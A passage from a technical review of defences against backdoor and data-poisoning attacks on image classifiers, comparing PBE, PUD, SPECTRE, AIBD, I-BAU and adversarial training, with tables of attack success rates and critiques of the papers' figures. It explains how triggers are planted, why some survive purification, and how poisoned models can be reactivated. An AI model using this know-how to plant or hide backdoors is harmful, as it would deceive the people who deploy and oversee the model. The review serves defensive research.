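$$\frac{1}{45{,}000}\sum_{k=1}^{45{,}000}\frac{k}{5{,}000+k} \;\approx\; 1-\tfrac19\ln 10 \;\approx\; 0.74.$$

A random ranking would score about 0.90, so even 0.93 would be hardly better than guessing.

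The figures make sense if the poisoned images are the positives and the ranking is reversed. A random ranking would then score 0.10. The first value, 0.25, means that the half-purified model sorts the images somewhat better than chance, and 0.93 means that it ranks most of the poisoned images above the clean ones. Niu and colleagues do rank poisoned images first in describing their method, but their evaluation section keeps the older description, with clean images first.

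Even on this reading, AP does not measure how many poisoned images remain in the part that goes into the next round, which is the number that matters most to the defender.

### SPECTRE, a filter that looks at the data

PUD's main addition is a second filter, SPECTRE, which Niu and colleagues took from Hayase and colleagues. SPECTRE builds on a simpler defence from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). Both defences start from the observation that images labelled with the target class form two groups in a backdoored model's internal representations, a large one of real airplanes and a smaller one of other pictures with the trigger. The older defence finds the direction in which the representations vary most and removes the images farthest out along it.

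This fails if the real airplanes vary more in some other direction. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, and the trigger shifts an image by 5 along the second. The older defence compares images along the first axis, where the poisoned ones look normal. SPECTRE first rescales the data so that the clean images vary equally in all directions, which makes the shift of 5 standard deviations stand out.

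The rescaling needs the mean and covariance of the clean images, which the defender can't compute directly because the data are mixed. SPECTRE therefore projects the representations onto a small number $k$ of dimensions and uses a robust estimator, one that a minority of corrupted points can't distort much. With the estimates $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$, each representation $h$ becomes $\tilde h = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\hat\mu)$. It then receives the outlier score

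$$\tau = \frac{\tilde h^{\top} Q\,\tilde h}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\kappa\,(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2-1}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the rescaled representations. With $\kappa=0$ the score is just the squared length of $\tilde h$ divided by $k$. With a very large $\kappa$, only the single most suspicious direction counts. Hayase and colleagues use $\kappa=4$ as a compromise. In a test with 500 poisoned images, that setting missed none of them, the squared length missed 3 and the single direction missed 118.

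SPECTRE removes 1.5 times as many images as the defender estimates are poisoned, then trains a new model on the rest. Against 250 images with the one-pixel trigger, it reduced the ASR from 89.0% to 0.1%, while the older defence left it at 88.0%. The defender has to supply the estimate, but Hayase and colleagues report that the result isn't sensitive to how many images the filter removes.

### The other parts of PUD

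A PUD defender has the backdoored model and a small sample that may contain poisoned images. In the main experiments this was 10% of the training data. SPECTRE cleans the sample once at the start. Each round then fine-tunes the model on adversarial examples, as PBE does, but with an extra term that keeps it close to a second model, the teacher:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(\tilde x';\theta),y\big)+\big\|f(\tilde x';\theta)-f(\tilde x';\eta^t)\big\|^2\Big].$$

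The teacher's weights $\eta$ are a running average of the weights of the models trained so far, called the students:

$$\eta^{t+1}=\alpha\,\eta^{t}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta^{t+1}.$$

The decay $\alpha$ is 0.99 at first and 0.999 later. If the teacher were updated only once per round, ten rounds at 0.99 would still leave $0.99^{10}\approx 90\%$ of the weight on its starting values, so it is presumably updated after every training step. The teacher is an average over many students, so it fluctuates less than any one of them. Niu and colleagues use the teacher rather than the latest student to rank the images by agreement with the backdoored model. SPECTRE then searches the images that pass this ranking.

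The images that the two filters reject are also useful, because the defender now has real examples of the trigger. PUD uses them for unlearning by gradient ascent, which means that training raises the loss for the attacker's label instead of lowering it:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D^p}\Big[-L\big(f(x;\theta),y\big)+\beta\sum_k\omega_k\,\big|\theta_k-\theta'_k\big|\Big],\qquad \omega_k=\frac1N\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_k}\right|.$$

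Here $D^p$ is the set of rejected images, and the sum runs over the individual weights of the network. The second term is needed because gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. Suppose a rejected image of a frog has the label "airplane". When the model gives "airplane" a probability of 0.9, the push against that class has a strength of only $1-0.9=0.1$. When the probability has fallen to 0.01, the strength is 0.99. The push is strongest after the backdoor has gone, when further training can only do damage. The penalty limits the damage by holding the weights near their old values. It holds a weight more firmly when its $\omega_k$ is larger.

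Gradient ascent also makes false alarms expensive. If a filter rejects a real, unaltered airplane, PUD trains the model not to recognise it.

### Counting the missed images

The following table shows how many poisoned CIFAR-10 images each method missed, calculated from the counts of Niu and colleagues.

| Attack | Poisoned images | PBE's ranking | SPECTRE | PUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 500 | 45 | 12 | 1 |
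| Blend | 500 | 17 | 8 | 0 |
| SIG | 500 | 27 | 11 | 0 |
| BadNets | 5,000 | 59 | 741 | 8 |
| Blend | 5,000 | 40 | 176 | 4 |
| SIG | 5,000 | 44 | 151 | 0 |

Of the 500 BadNets images, PBE's ranking missed 9% and SPECTRE missed 2.4%. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss $500\times0.09\times0.024\approx1.1$ images, and PUD missed 1. In the larger BadNets experiment, the same calculation gives 8.7, and PUD missed 8. This supports Niu and colleagues' claim that the filters complement each other. The claim makes sense because PBE's ranking compares two models' responses to an image, while SPECTRE compares the images with each other.

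With 5,000 poisoned images, PBE does better than SPECTRE, reversing the earlier result. PBE missed about as many poisoned images as before, although there were ten times as many to find, while SPECTRE missed nearly 15% of the BadNets images. A plausible reason is that SPECTRE looks for a minority within a class. If the attacker picks 5,000 of the 50,000 training images at random and relabels them as airplanes, about 500 of them were already airplanes. The class then contains 5,000 poisoned images and only about 4,500 clean ones, so the robust estimator may treat the trigger as normal. In the experiments of Hayase and colleagues, the poisoned images were always a minority, with at most about 1,000 beside 5,000 clean ones.

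That explanation holds only if the 500 poisoned images in the smaller experiment were spread through the whole training set. They may instead have been the poisoned part of a 5,000-image sample. In that case, most of the target class would have been poisoned in both experiments, and the reversal would need another explanation.

The counts leave out the clean images each filter removed, so they can mislead. If SPECTRE again removed 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned, it removed 7,500 of the 9,500 images with the target label. Removing 7,500 at random would then have caught about 3,950 of the 5,000 poisoned images, and SPECTRE caught only about 300 more than that for BadNets (4,259). Against AdvDoor, whose trigger is itself a universal adversarial perturbation, SPECTRE caught only 2,740, while PBE's ranking caught 4,940.

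### From missed images to attack success

In a separate comparison, the defender had all the training data. SPECTRE trained a new model on the filtered images, while PBE and PUD repaired a backdoored one. The ASRs are below, with the number of missed images in brackets.

| Attack | SPECTRE | PBE | PUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.08% (741) | 11.30% (59) | 1.10% (8) |
| Blend | 39.67% (176) | 1.16% (40) | 0.91% (4) |
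| SIG | 98.17% (151) | 1.76% (44) | 0.38% (0) |

Within each row, fewer missed images go with a lower ASR, as expected, but some of the reported figures are inconsistent or unexplained. The number of poisoned images in these experiments is 500 in the text but 5,000 in the table of counts. The PBE figures match those from 2022, although the backdoored models seem to be different. Blend, for example, starts from an ASR of 93.54% here but started from 100% in 2022. For WaNet, however, PBE's result has changed from 93.67 / 0.86 to 89.30 / 6.70 without explanation. The SIG result for SPECTRE is also odd, since Li and colleagues needed 500 poisoned images to reach an ASR of just 62% with SIG.

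PUD's advantage over filtering followed by retraining is large enough to hold despite these problems, but this table does not establish its exact lead over PBE.

### Two sets of figures for PBE

Niu and colleagues also ran PBE under PUD's conditions, with only a 10% sample of the CIFAR-10 training data. Each cell gives ACC / ASR in percent.

| Attack | PBE, all training data (2022) | PBE, 10% sample (2024) | PUD, 10% sample |
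|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.02 / 11.30 | 87.91 / 3.41 | 93.34 / 1.44 |
| Blend | 93.04 / 1.16 | 90.88 / 1.15 | 92.01 / 0.55 |
| SIG | 93.56 / 1.76 | 89.35 / 3.53 | 92.48 / 0.31 |
| Input-aware | 93.01 / 1.12 | 92.33 / 0.57 | 92.32 / 0.53 |
| WaNet | 93.67 / 0.86 | 93.84 / 0.83 | 94.07 / 0.76 |

The BadNets row shows why a PBE result should always be quoted with its setting. With all the training data, PBE can train on 35,000 images in its last rounds, which keeps accuracy high, but with the sample it never has more than 5,000, and accuracy falls almost 7 points from 94.67%.

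The lower ASR is harder to explain, because a similar number of missed images would make up a larger share of the small sample, which should strengthen the backdoor. Perhaps the 2024 run used stronger perturbations, which would lower both accuracy and ASR, but the two papers don't give enough detail to tell whether it did.

PUD did better than PBE on the same sample in every row, except that its accuracy was 0.01 points lower for the input-aware attack. The improvement was greatest for BadNets and SIG. On GTSRB, PUD kept accuracy above 97% and ASR below 1% for all five attacks, which fixes the main weakness of PBE's earlier results there. Its accuracy was also higher than adversarial fine-tuning achieved on a clean set for every attack, and its ASR was lower for all except BadNets (0.92% compared with 0.47%). However, the clean set had half as many images, so this comparison does not isolate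 the effect of cleaner data.

### Which part of PUD does the work

An ablation on the Blend attack adds PUD's components to PBE one at a time. Robust accuracy, which PUD also tries to raise, is the share of adversarial examples that the repaired model classifies correctly. The paper reports the amount of computation without a unit.

| Version | ASR | ACC | Cost | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
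| PBE | 1.15 | 90.88 | 346 | 50.64 |
| PBE + gradient ascent | 0.48 | 90.61 | 401 | 50.67 |
| PBE + teacher | 0.84 | 90.36 | 419 | 56.74 |
| PBE + SPECTRE | 1.02 | 92.36 | 457 | 61.13 |
| PUD | 0.55 | 92.01 | 664 | 59.35 |

Gradient ascent lowers the ASR most, and SPECTRE recovers the most accuracy. The full method takes nearly twice as much computation as PBE, and its ASR is 0.07 points higher than that of PBE with gradient ascent alone, a difference of only about six test images. Niu and colleagues write that adding SPECTRE makes the ASR worse because some poisoned images stay in the data, but in their table the ASR falls from 1.15% to 1.02%.

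Blend was an unfortunate choice for this test because PBE alone already brings its ASR close to the roughly 0.7% that a benign model would produce by ordinary mistakes. An ablation on BadNets, where PBE left an ASR of 3.41%, would better show which component protects against missed images.

### Earlier defences without a clean set

Mu and colleagues describe PBE as, to their knowledge, the first defence that works without an extra clean data set, and Niu and colleagues make the same claim for PUD. Taken literally, the claim is wrong. The 2018 work on spectral signatures already removed poisoned images from training data. Hayase and colleagues also state that the defender has no clean validation data in their method, SPECTRE, which PUD uses as a component.

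Li and colleagues also worked without clean data. Their method trains a new model on the poisoned data and relies on the fact that networks learn a trigger much faster than they learn to classify clean images. During the first 20 of 100 epochs, training pushes an image's loss back up whenever it drops below 0.5. Poisoned images still fall below that threshold because the model learns them so quickly. The method then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss and later applies gradient ascent to them. In a BadNets test on CIFAR-10, all the images it set aside were poisoned, compared with 26% when the threshold was zero.

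The final ASRs on CIFAR-10 were 3.04% for BadNets, 0.09% for SIG and 16.23% for Blend. PBE did better on Blend and worse on the other two, but the networks were different. The network of Li and colleagues started at only 89% accuracy on clean data. Their method also withstood much heavier poisoning, reducing the ASR of BadNets to 4.98% even with half the training data poisoned. Niu and colleagues cite this work as one of the sources for their own gradient ascent step.

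A narrower version of the claim may hold, namely that PBE was the first to repair a finished model with partly poisoned data. How much that is worth depends on what the defender has:

| Method | Images needed | Must the defender control training? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Small clean set | No |
| PBE (2022) | All training data, possibly poisoned | No |
| PUD | Small sample, possibly poisoned | No |
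| PUD as a data filter | All training data, possibly poisoned | Yes |
| SPECTRE | All training data, possibly poisoned | Yes |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | All training data, possibly poisoned | Yes |

Someone who has all the training data and enough computing power to fine-tune repeatedly on 70% of it could usually train a new model instead. The original PBE therefore competes directly with Anti-Backdoor Learning, even though their settings formally differ. Repair is the sensible choice in PUD's setting, because a new model trained on 5,000 images would be far less accurate than the one the defender already has. The defender still needs labels for the sample, full access to the model's weights, and a guess at the poisoned share for SPECTRE.

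### Later work

*Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) tests leading purification methods with clean, synthetic and external images, and with images carefully filtered from the backdoored model's training data, the kind of set that PBE and PUD build. The filtered sets preserved accuracy well but sometimes failed to remove the backdoor. PBE shows the same pattern on CIFAR-10, with strong accuracy but a weak result against BadNets. The paper proposes altering the images to match the representations that the model has learned. Adversarial perturbations also adapt images to the model, but for the opposite purpose of making it fail.

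*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) starts from evidence that backdoors can persist after purification. The attacker it considers can't see the repaired model's weights or the data used for the repair, but can query the model and use its outputs to compute a perturbation for each image that reactivates what is left of the backdoor. Mu et al. and Niu et al. measured the attack success rate with the original trigger, which is an easier test for a defense to pass.

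## Adversarial training from scratch on poisoned data

A defender who trains a new model on the poisoned data, instead of repairing the old one, can use adversarial training from the start. At every step, the defender attacks the current model on each image of the batch and then trains on the perturbed images:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{r\in S}\;L\big(f(x_i+r;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $y_i$ is whatever label the training data give. The formula closely resembles the one for adversarial fine-tuning, but in several experiments, models adversarially trained from scratch responded to the trigger more reliably than models trained normally.

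### How adversarial training can strengthen a trigger

In the ten-image example from the previous section, the model already had a backdoor, so the attack put part of the trigger into the nine clean images. These outweighed the one poisoned image, so the target class's trigger weight $u_t$ fell.

An untrained model hasn't learned the trigger, so the attack on the clean images doesn't produce it, and training on these images leaves $u_t$ unchanged. The poisoned image contains the whole trigger and has a false label. The model gives each of ten classes a probability of about 10% at first, so training on this image raises $u_t$ by $(1-0.1)\times 1=0.9$.

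Once the model responds to the trigger, the attack starts to produce the trigger, but the size limit may keep the effect small. With the earlier figures of 8 brightness levels for the attack and 128 for the patch, the perturbation of a clean image contains at most one sixteenth of the trigger. If the model gives the nine perturbed clean images a 10% probability for the target class, together they lower $u_t$ by $9\times0.1\times\tfrac{1}{16}\approx0.06$. The attack can also remove only a sixteenth of the trigger from the poisoned image. The false label therefore keeps raising $u_t$ until the model gives that label a probability of about 94%.

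Adversarial training also helps attackers who leave the labels correct, but in a different way. An airplane picture with the trigger still shows an airplane, and a model that is already confident about the picture learns little from the trigger. Adversarial training takes away this confidence because its perturbations can erase or reverse faint cues such as textures. They can't erase a bright patch, so the patch becomes one of the few reliable signs of the class.

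### Weng and colleagues: more robust to attacks, less to triggers

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, measured this second effect by training networks on the same poisoned data with and without adversarial training. The backdoor attack pasted a small sticker into the bottom right corner of 5% of the training images, all correctly labeled and from the target class. For ImageNet, the 5% must be a share of the target class, because a single class makes up only about 0.1% of the data set. The adversarial attack could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for handwritten digits. All figures are percentages.

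| Data set | ACC, ordinary training | ACC, adversarial training | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1 | 98.8 | 17.2 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0 | 79.3 | 64.1 | 99.9 |
| ImageNet | 72.4 | 55.5 | 3.9 | 65.4 |

Adversarial training also made attacks with little poisoned data or a small trigger more successful. With 1% poisoning on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 15.2% after ordinary training and 88.9% after adversarial training. With a single-pixel trigger, it rose from 31.1% to 69.8%. The supplement by Weng and colleagues also reports increases when the perturbation's Euclidean length was limited and when the network was twice as wide. They also tried a training method that can guarantee, for some images, that no perturbation within the limit changes the network's answer. On CIFAR-10 with 0.5% poisoning, this method raised the ASR from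 81.8% to 100%.

Weng and colleagues attribute the result to the kinds of features the two networks use. They plotted how strongly each network's prediction depended on each pixel, and the adversarially trained network relied more on shapes a person would recognise. They argue that a trigger is also a robust feature, so an adversarially trained network picks it up more easily. The evidence for this is thin, and one reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, called the explanation too weak because it rested on an image example.

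One of their results also fits the explanation poorly. A trigger that only switches off the blue channel in a small area is hardly a recognisable shape, yet its ASR on CIFAR-10 rose from 33.5% to 72.4%. The size of the change explains this result better, since switching off the blue channel can change a pixel's blue value by far more than 8 levels.

The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) suggests a narrower claim, that robust models tend to pick up triggers that agree with the class. The main experiment supports no more than that. With false labels, the same kind of sticker already reached an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training, so adversarial training could not raise it further.

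Weng and colleagues also report that Neural Cleanse, the method that reconstructs the trigger, works better on adversarially trained models. Against a complicated watermark on CIFAR-10, it left an ASR of 39.3% in the ordinary model and 1.2% in the adversarially trained one. But the attacker used false labels for the ordinary model and correct labels for the adversarially trained one, so the training method may not be the cause of the difference.

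### Gao and colleagues: the perturbation has to suit the trigger

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried four kinds of perturbation in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*. Two had the usual limits, one on the change to each pixel and the other on the perturbation's Euclidean length. "Spatial" perturbations move pixels slightly instead of recolouring them. "Perceptual" perturbations are limited in how much they alter a network's internal activations.

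Against a patch of 3 by 3 pixels on CIFAR-10, training with the per-pixel limit confirmed the result of Weng and colleagues. At 12/255 the ASR was still 100%, although accuracy had dropped to about 80%. Spatial training lowered the ASR to 3.03% with an accuracy of 84.21%. Against Blend, which spreads a faint picture over the whole image, the per-pixel limit worked well even at 4/255, while spatial training left an ASR of about 80%. Training with every kind of perturbation worked against WaNet's warp.

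This is probably because moving pixels around scrambles a small checkerboard but hardly affects a picture that covers the whole image, while changes with a per-pixel limit do little to the checkerboard and a lot to a faint blend. In the journal version, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested blends of different strengths, and the results support this explanation. Training with a limit of 8/255 almost removed the backdoor for blends of up to 15%, but only lowered the ASR at 20%.

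Adversarial fine-tuning unlearns the backdoor by adding something like the trigger to clean images that keep their true labels. In Gao and colleagues' account, spatial adversarial training instead damages the real trigger on the poisoned images, so the network can no longer rely on it. Both effects may occur at once, and the experiments don't separate them.

The experiments on training from scratch include a comparison with random perturbations, which the work on adversarial fine-tuning lacks. The table pairs models trained on adversarial perturbations with models of similar accuracy trained on random ones.

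| Attack | Training | ACC | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Ordinary | 94.82 | 100.00 |
| BadNets | Spatial, adversarial | 84.21 | 3.03 |
| BadNets | Spatial, random | 83.68 | 44.98 |
| Blend | Ordinary | 94.50 | 98.47 |
| Blend | Per pixel, adversarial | 87.17 | 4.56 |
| Blend | Random noise | 86.92 | 56.86 |

For the same loss of accuracy, adversarial perturbations removed far more of the backdoor than random shifts did. General insensitivity to small changes therefore does not fully explain the effect, at least when the defender trains a new model. Stronger random shifts eventually brought BadNets down to 9.89%, at an accuracy of 80.49%.

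Adversarial training does not stop every backdoor with a faint trigger. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes one whose trigger is itself a kind of adversarial perturbation, and the training did not lower its ASR.

### A disagreement about large perturbations

Gao and colleagues report that training with a per-pixel limit of 16/255 defeats the patch, with an ASR near zero and an accuracy of about 70%. They call the findings of Weng and colleagues incomplete for having "ignored the effects of perturbation budgets". This criticism is unfair, because the supplement by Weng and colleagues includes a run with the same limit, which had an ASR of 100% and an accuracy of 62.8%.

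Both attacks used correct labels, but the networks and the stickers differed, and the number of poisoned images may have too. The limit alone can't explain why the trigger disappeared in one experiment, because 16 levels is a small fraction of the change a black-and-white patch makes. The disagreement matters little in practice, since few defenders would accept such a loss of accuracy.

### Combining two kinds of perturbation

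Because a defender doesn't know which trigger to expect, Gao and colleagues apply a spatial perturbation and then a per-pixel perturbation, which they call composite adversarial training. In the 2022 tests on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate of seven attacks from 97.24% to 2.44%, and no attack stayed above 6%. In these tests, the images poisoned with BadNets had false labels.

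Average accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 75.89% to 56.18%, and one version of Blend still had an ASR of 22.88%. Repair lowers accuracy much less. The models that Niu and colleagues repaired with PUD, also without a clean set, stayed above 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Adversarial training also works less well when more of the data is poisoned. In the composite tests, only 1% of the training data was poisoned with BadNets. When Gao and colleagues raised the rate to 5% and 10% in the journal version, composite training lowered the ASR but didn't remove the backdoor. Spatial training alone also failed against falsely labelled patches at 10%, the usual rate in the repair experiments. These results would be expected if every poisoned image reinforces the link between the trigger and the target label. Gao and colleagues reply that attackers can rarely control so much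 of the data.

### Geiping and colleagues: training on imitation poison

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, had already changed what the defender trains on. Ordinary adversarial training prepares a model for perturbed test images. A poisoning attack perturbs the training images, so they imitate the poisoner instead:

1. Split each batch at random into a "poison" part and a "target" part.
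2. Choose a wrong label for the target images.
3. Perturb the poison images so that training on them would push the model towards that wrong label.
4. Train on both parts with their original labels.

Most of the tests concern attacks without a trigger, in which the attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular image. One such attack succeeded in all 20 trials on an undefended model. The imitation method reduced its success rate to 10%, with an accuracy of 88.64%, while ordinary adversarial training reduced it to 5%, with an accuracy of 77.80%. Each trial involves a single image, so the success rates differ by one image, but the imitation method's accuracy is about 11 points higher.

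They also tested a 4×4-pixel patch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data, again with correct labels. The patch was either random noise or the Firefox logo. The table gives the ASR in percent for each defence.

| Patches added during training | Noise trigger | Logo trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.89 | 79.68 |
| Random noise | 29.77 | 66.06 |
| Optimised to do the most harm | 62.70 | 79.86 |
| Cut from other training images | 25.80 | 25.62 |

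Patches cut from other images worked best and kept accuracy above 91%. The optimised patches, the closest equivalent of an adversarial example, barely helped and took about six hours of training instead of 17 minutes. Geiping and colleagues say the worst patch is hard to find by optimisation. Adversarial perturbations therefore have an advantage over random ones only if the attack can search the right family of changes.

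Cutting patches from other images is the same as CutMix, an existing data augmentation method. Gao and colleagues later tested CutMix and found that it weakens patch attacks with correct labels but does poorly against those with false labels, so the good result for the logo may not carry over to the standard BadNets attack.

All three groups found that ordinary adversarial training lowers accuracy considerably on CIFAR-10. Weng's group and Gao's group also found that training with the usual small change to every pixel can strengthen a patch trigger. Gao's group and Geiping's group both showed that the effect on backdoors depends on the kind of perturbation. Weng's group tested only limited changes to pixel values, so the trade-off they reported doesn't cover the spatial perturbations or added patches that worked against patch triggers in the other two studies.

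### Attacking the poisoned images to find them

A defender can also attack the training images without adding the results to the training set, as Yin, Wang and colleagues do in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. They ran PGD on models trained with six kinds of poisoned data and counted the steps until the predicted class of each image changed. Triggered images needed more steps than clean ones for all six attacks. At least 40% of the triggered images whose prediction changed were assigned their true class, whereas an even spread over the nine non-target classes would give about 11%.

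Both findings are plausible. The trigger makes the model very confident, so the gradient is small and the perturbation takes longer to build up. A perturbation that cancels the trigger leaves an ordinary picture, such as one of a frog, which the model can classify correctly.

The defence, called AIBD, turns the two findings into a filter and a way to correct labels:

1. Train a model on all the data, which gives it the backdoor.
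2. Attack every training image, and record the number of steps $k_i$ and the new label $\hat y_i$.
3. Multiply $k_i$ by a factor that is larger for images with a small gradient, which separates the two groups further.
4. Treat the 20% of images with the highest values as suspects and give each suspect its label $\hat y_i$.
5. Train on the whole set and check the accuracy.
6. If accuracy is too low, repeat steps 4 and 5 with 18%, then 16%, and so on down to 2%.

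The search relies on accuracy because the defender can't measure the ASR. With 5,000 poisoned images among 50,000, a share of 20% includes at least 5,000 clean images. An untargeted attack moves a clean image out of its true class, so their new labels are wrong and accuracy drops. As the share falls toward the real poisoning rate, fewer clean images get wrong labels and accuracy levels off. AIBD stops at the largest share where this happens, because a smaller one would leave poisoned images in place.

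### Results of AIBD on six attacks

The figures are for CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, as ACC / ASR in percent. Trojan is the same attack as TrojanNN.

| Attack | Ordinary training | AIBD |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 87.18 / 98.43 | 85.34 / 0.28 |
| Blend | 87.04 / 100.00 | 84.91 / 0.73 |
| SIG | 85.75 / 99.98 | 83.90 / 0.33 |
| WaNet | 86.35 / 100.00 | 85.39 / 0.28 |
| Trojan | 87.48 / 100.00 | 85.48 / 0.11 |
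| Input-aware | 87.08 / 99.99 | 84.89 / 0.23 |

Accuracy started lower than in the other CIFAR-10 experiments because Yin and colleagues did not crop or flip the training images. On GTSRB, a traffic sign dataset, every attack success rate (ASR) ended at 0.20% or less, and average accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

The filter caught 96.66% of the BadNets images and missed about 167 of 5,000. In Mu and colleagues' experiments, PBE's ranking missed far fewer, yet the repaired model kept an ASR of 11.30%. Relabelling probably explains the difference. PBE discards the images it suspects, while AIBD trains on about 4,800 images that carry the real trigger, rather than a substitute for it, and no longer have the target label.

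The new labels don't need to be correct. When Yin and colleagues gave the suspect samples random labels, the average ASR was 1.26% and accuracy was 83.24%, compared with 0.33% and 84.99% for adversarial labels. Most of the protection comes from breaking the link between the trigger and the target class, and the adversarial labels mainly preserve accuracy. Gradient ascent on the suspect samples did worse on both measures, with an ASR of 2.77% and accuracy of 78.52%.

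AIBD is weaker at low poisoning rates, with a higher ASR when only 1% of the data was poisoned. The smallest share of the data its search considers is 2%, so at that poisoning rate at least half of the images in it are clean. The relabelling also assumes that the attacker changed the labels. An attack that keeps them correct, like the original SIG, poisons images that really are airplanes, and an untargeted adversarial attack would move them away from the correct label.

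AIBD starts from poisoned data, but it appears to be a repair method. Accuracy was already above 76% after one epoch of retraining, which suggests that retraining starts from the backdoored model.

### When an adversarial example can replace the trigger

An attack can only exploit what the model has learned, so adversarial examples can resemble triggered images only once the model has a backdoor. But Li and colleagues found that networks learn a trigger much faster than the ordinary task, so most of adversarial training takes place on a model that already responds to the trigger.

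From then on, the labels matter more. In adversarial training on poisoned data, the model is trained on the false labels again in every epoch, whereas a clean set gives every perturbed image its true label and doesn't teach the trigger again. PBE's ranking and AIBD's relabelling deal with this by using a backdoored model to find the poisoned images. Someone who wants to train a new model could first train a backdoored one, only to detect the poisoned images.

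The perturbation must also be able to reproduce the trigger, but how closely depends on the labels. Adversarial fine-tuning reduced the ASR of BadNets to 1.09%, although a small perturbation can hardly reproduce its white-square trigger. When the labels are correct, each training step whose perturbation contains even a little of the trigger lowers the weight the network gives it, and no other image raises that weight again. If poisoned images remain in the training set, they do raise it, and a perturbation that reproduces only a sixteenth of the trigger leaves the backdoor almost intact.

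## Searching for one perturbation that fits all images

Adversarial fine-tuning perturbs each image separately, while Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for one pattern that makes the model assign all images to that class. A universal perturbation is a compromise between the two, in which the defender looks for one change that makes the model misclassify as many clean images as possible, no matter which wrong classes it chooses. The defender then trains the model to classify the changed images correctly.

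A fixed trigger is itself a universal perturbation, so the search has a good chance of finding something that acts like it. A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows why sharing the perturbation should help. Suppose the loss gradient of every image has a part of length 0.3 along the trigger and a part of length 1 in a random direction that differs from image to image. Averaging over $n$ images keeps the shared part and shrinks the rest to about $1/\sqrt n$. The cosine between the averaged gradient and the trigger is then

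$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.3^2+1/n}},$$

which is 0.29 for one image, 0.69 for ten and 0.95 for a hundred. The search therefore gets less precise as the clean set shrinks. It can also go wrong with plenty of images, because benign models have universal perturbations too, and these have no connection to a trigger.

### The minimax problem in I-BAU

I-BAU, the method of Zeng and colleagues, combines the search and the retraining in one problem:

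$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\;H(\delta,\theta),\qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f(x_i+\delta;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner problem is to find the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss for the correct labels the most, and the outer problem is to find weights $\theta$ that withstand it. The only difference from ordinary adversarial training is that all $n$ images share the same $\delta$. The inner search uses the correct labels because the defender doesn't know the target class, and this also lets it handle all-to-all backdoors.

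The obvious way to solve the problem is to alternate between finding a universal perturbation and training the model against it. Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times on a model backdoored with BadNets, using an existing algorithm for universal perturbations. The ASR tended to fall, but slowly and erratically, and it varied widely between runs.

The existing algorithm adds up perturbations computed for single images, and these can cancel each other out. The training step also treats the perturbation $\delta$ as a constant, which gives the right gradient only if $\delta$ is the exact maximum, and a search that stops after a few steps doesn't reach that maximum.

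### What the implicit hypergradient corrects

Changing the weights also changes which perturbation the search finds, so $\delta$ depends on $\theta$. The chain rule gives the full gradient, called the hypergradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\, H\big(\delta(\theta),\theta\big)=\nabla_\theta H+\Big(\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta H .$$

Simple alternation uses only the first term. The second needs $\partial\delta/\partial\theta$, the rate at which the perturbation responds to the weights. At a peak inside the size limit, $\nabla_\delta H=0$, and this stays true as $\theta$ changes. Differentiating the equation with respect to $\theta$ gives

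$$A\,\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}+B=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}=-A^{-1}B,$$

where $A$ contains the second derivatives of $H$ with respect to $\delta$ and $B$ the mixed derivatives with respect to $\delta$ and $\theta$.

This derivation is odd because it assumes $\nabla_\delta H=0$, which makes the second term zero, so the correction does nothing. Zeng and colleagues reply that optimisation methods of this kind tolerate inaccurate second derivatives. A short calculation, which they don't give, shows the benefit more clearly. If the search stops at a small distance $e$ from the peak, the first term is wrong by about $B^\top e$. The gradient $\nabla_\delta H$ is then about $Ae$, so the second term is about $-B^\top A^{-1}Ae=-B^\top e$, which cancels the error in the first.

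For $H=\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$ with $\theta=1$, the peak is at $\delta=1$ and the true gradient is 1. If the search stops at $\delta=0.6$, simple alternation gives a gradient of 0.6. The correction adds $1\times(1-0.6)=0.4$, which brings the gradient to 1.

These matrices are too large to compute directly because a neural network has so many weights. I-BAU instead approximates the product it needs with five steps of an iterative solver, and it doesn't have to store the intermediate steps of the search for the perturbation.

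ASR fell faster and more smoothly with I-BAU than with simple alternation. But I-BAU also searches for $\delta$ differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the hypergradient.

### What the theorems cover

The convergence theorem states that the approximate hypergradient approaches the exact one as the inner search takes more steps. It assumes that the loss is strongly convex in $\delta$, although a search for a maximum would need strong concavity. The loss of a deep network generally has neither property.

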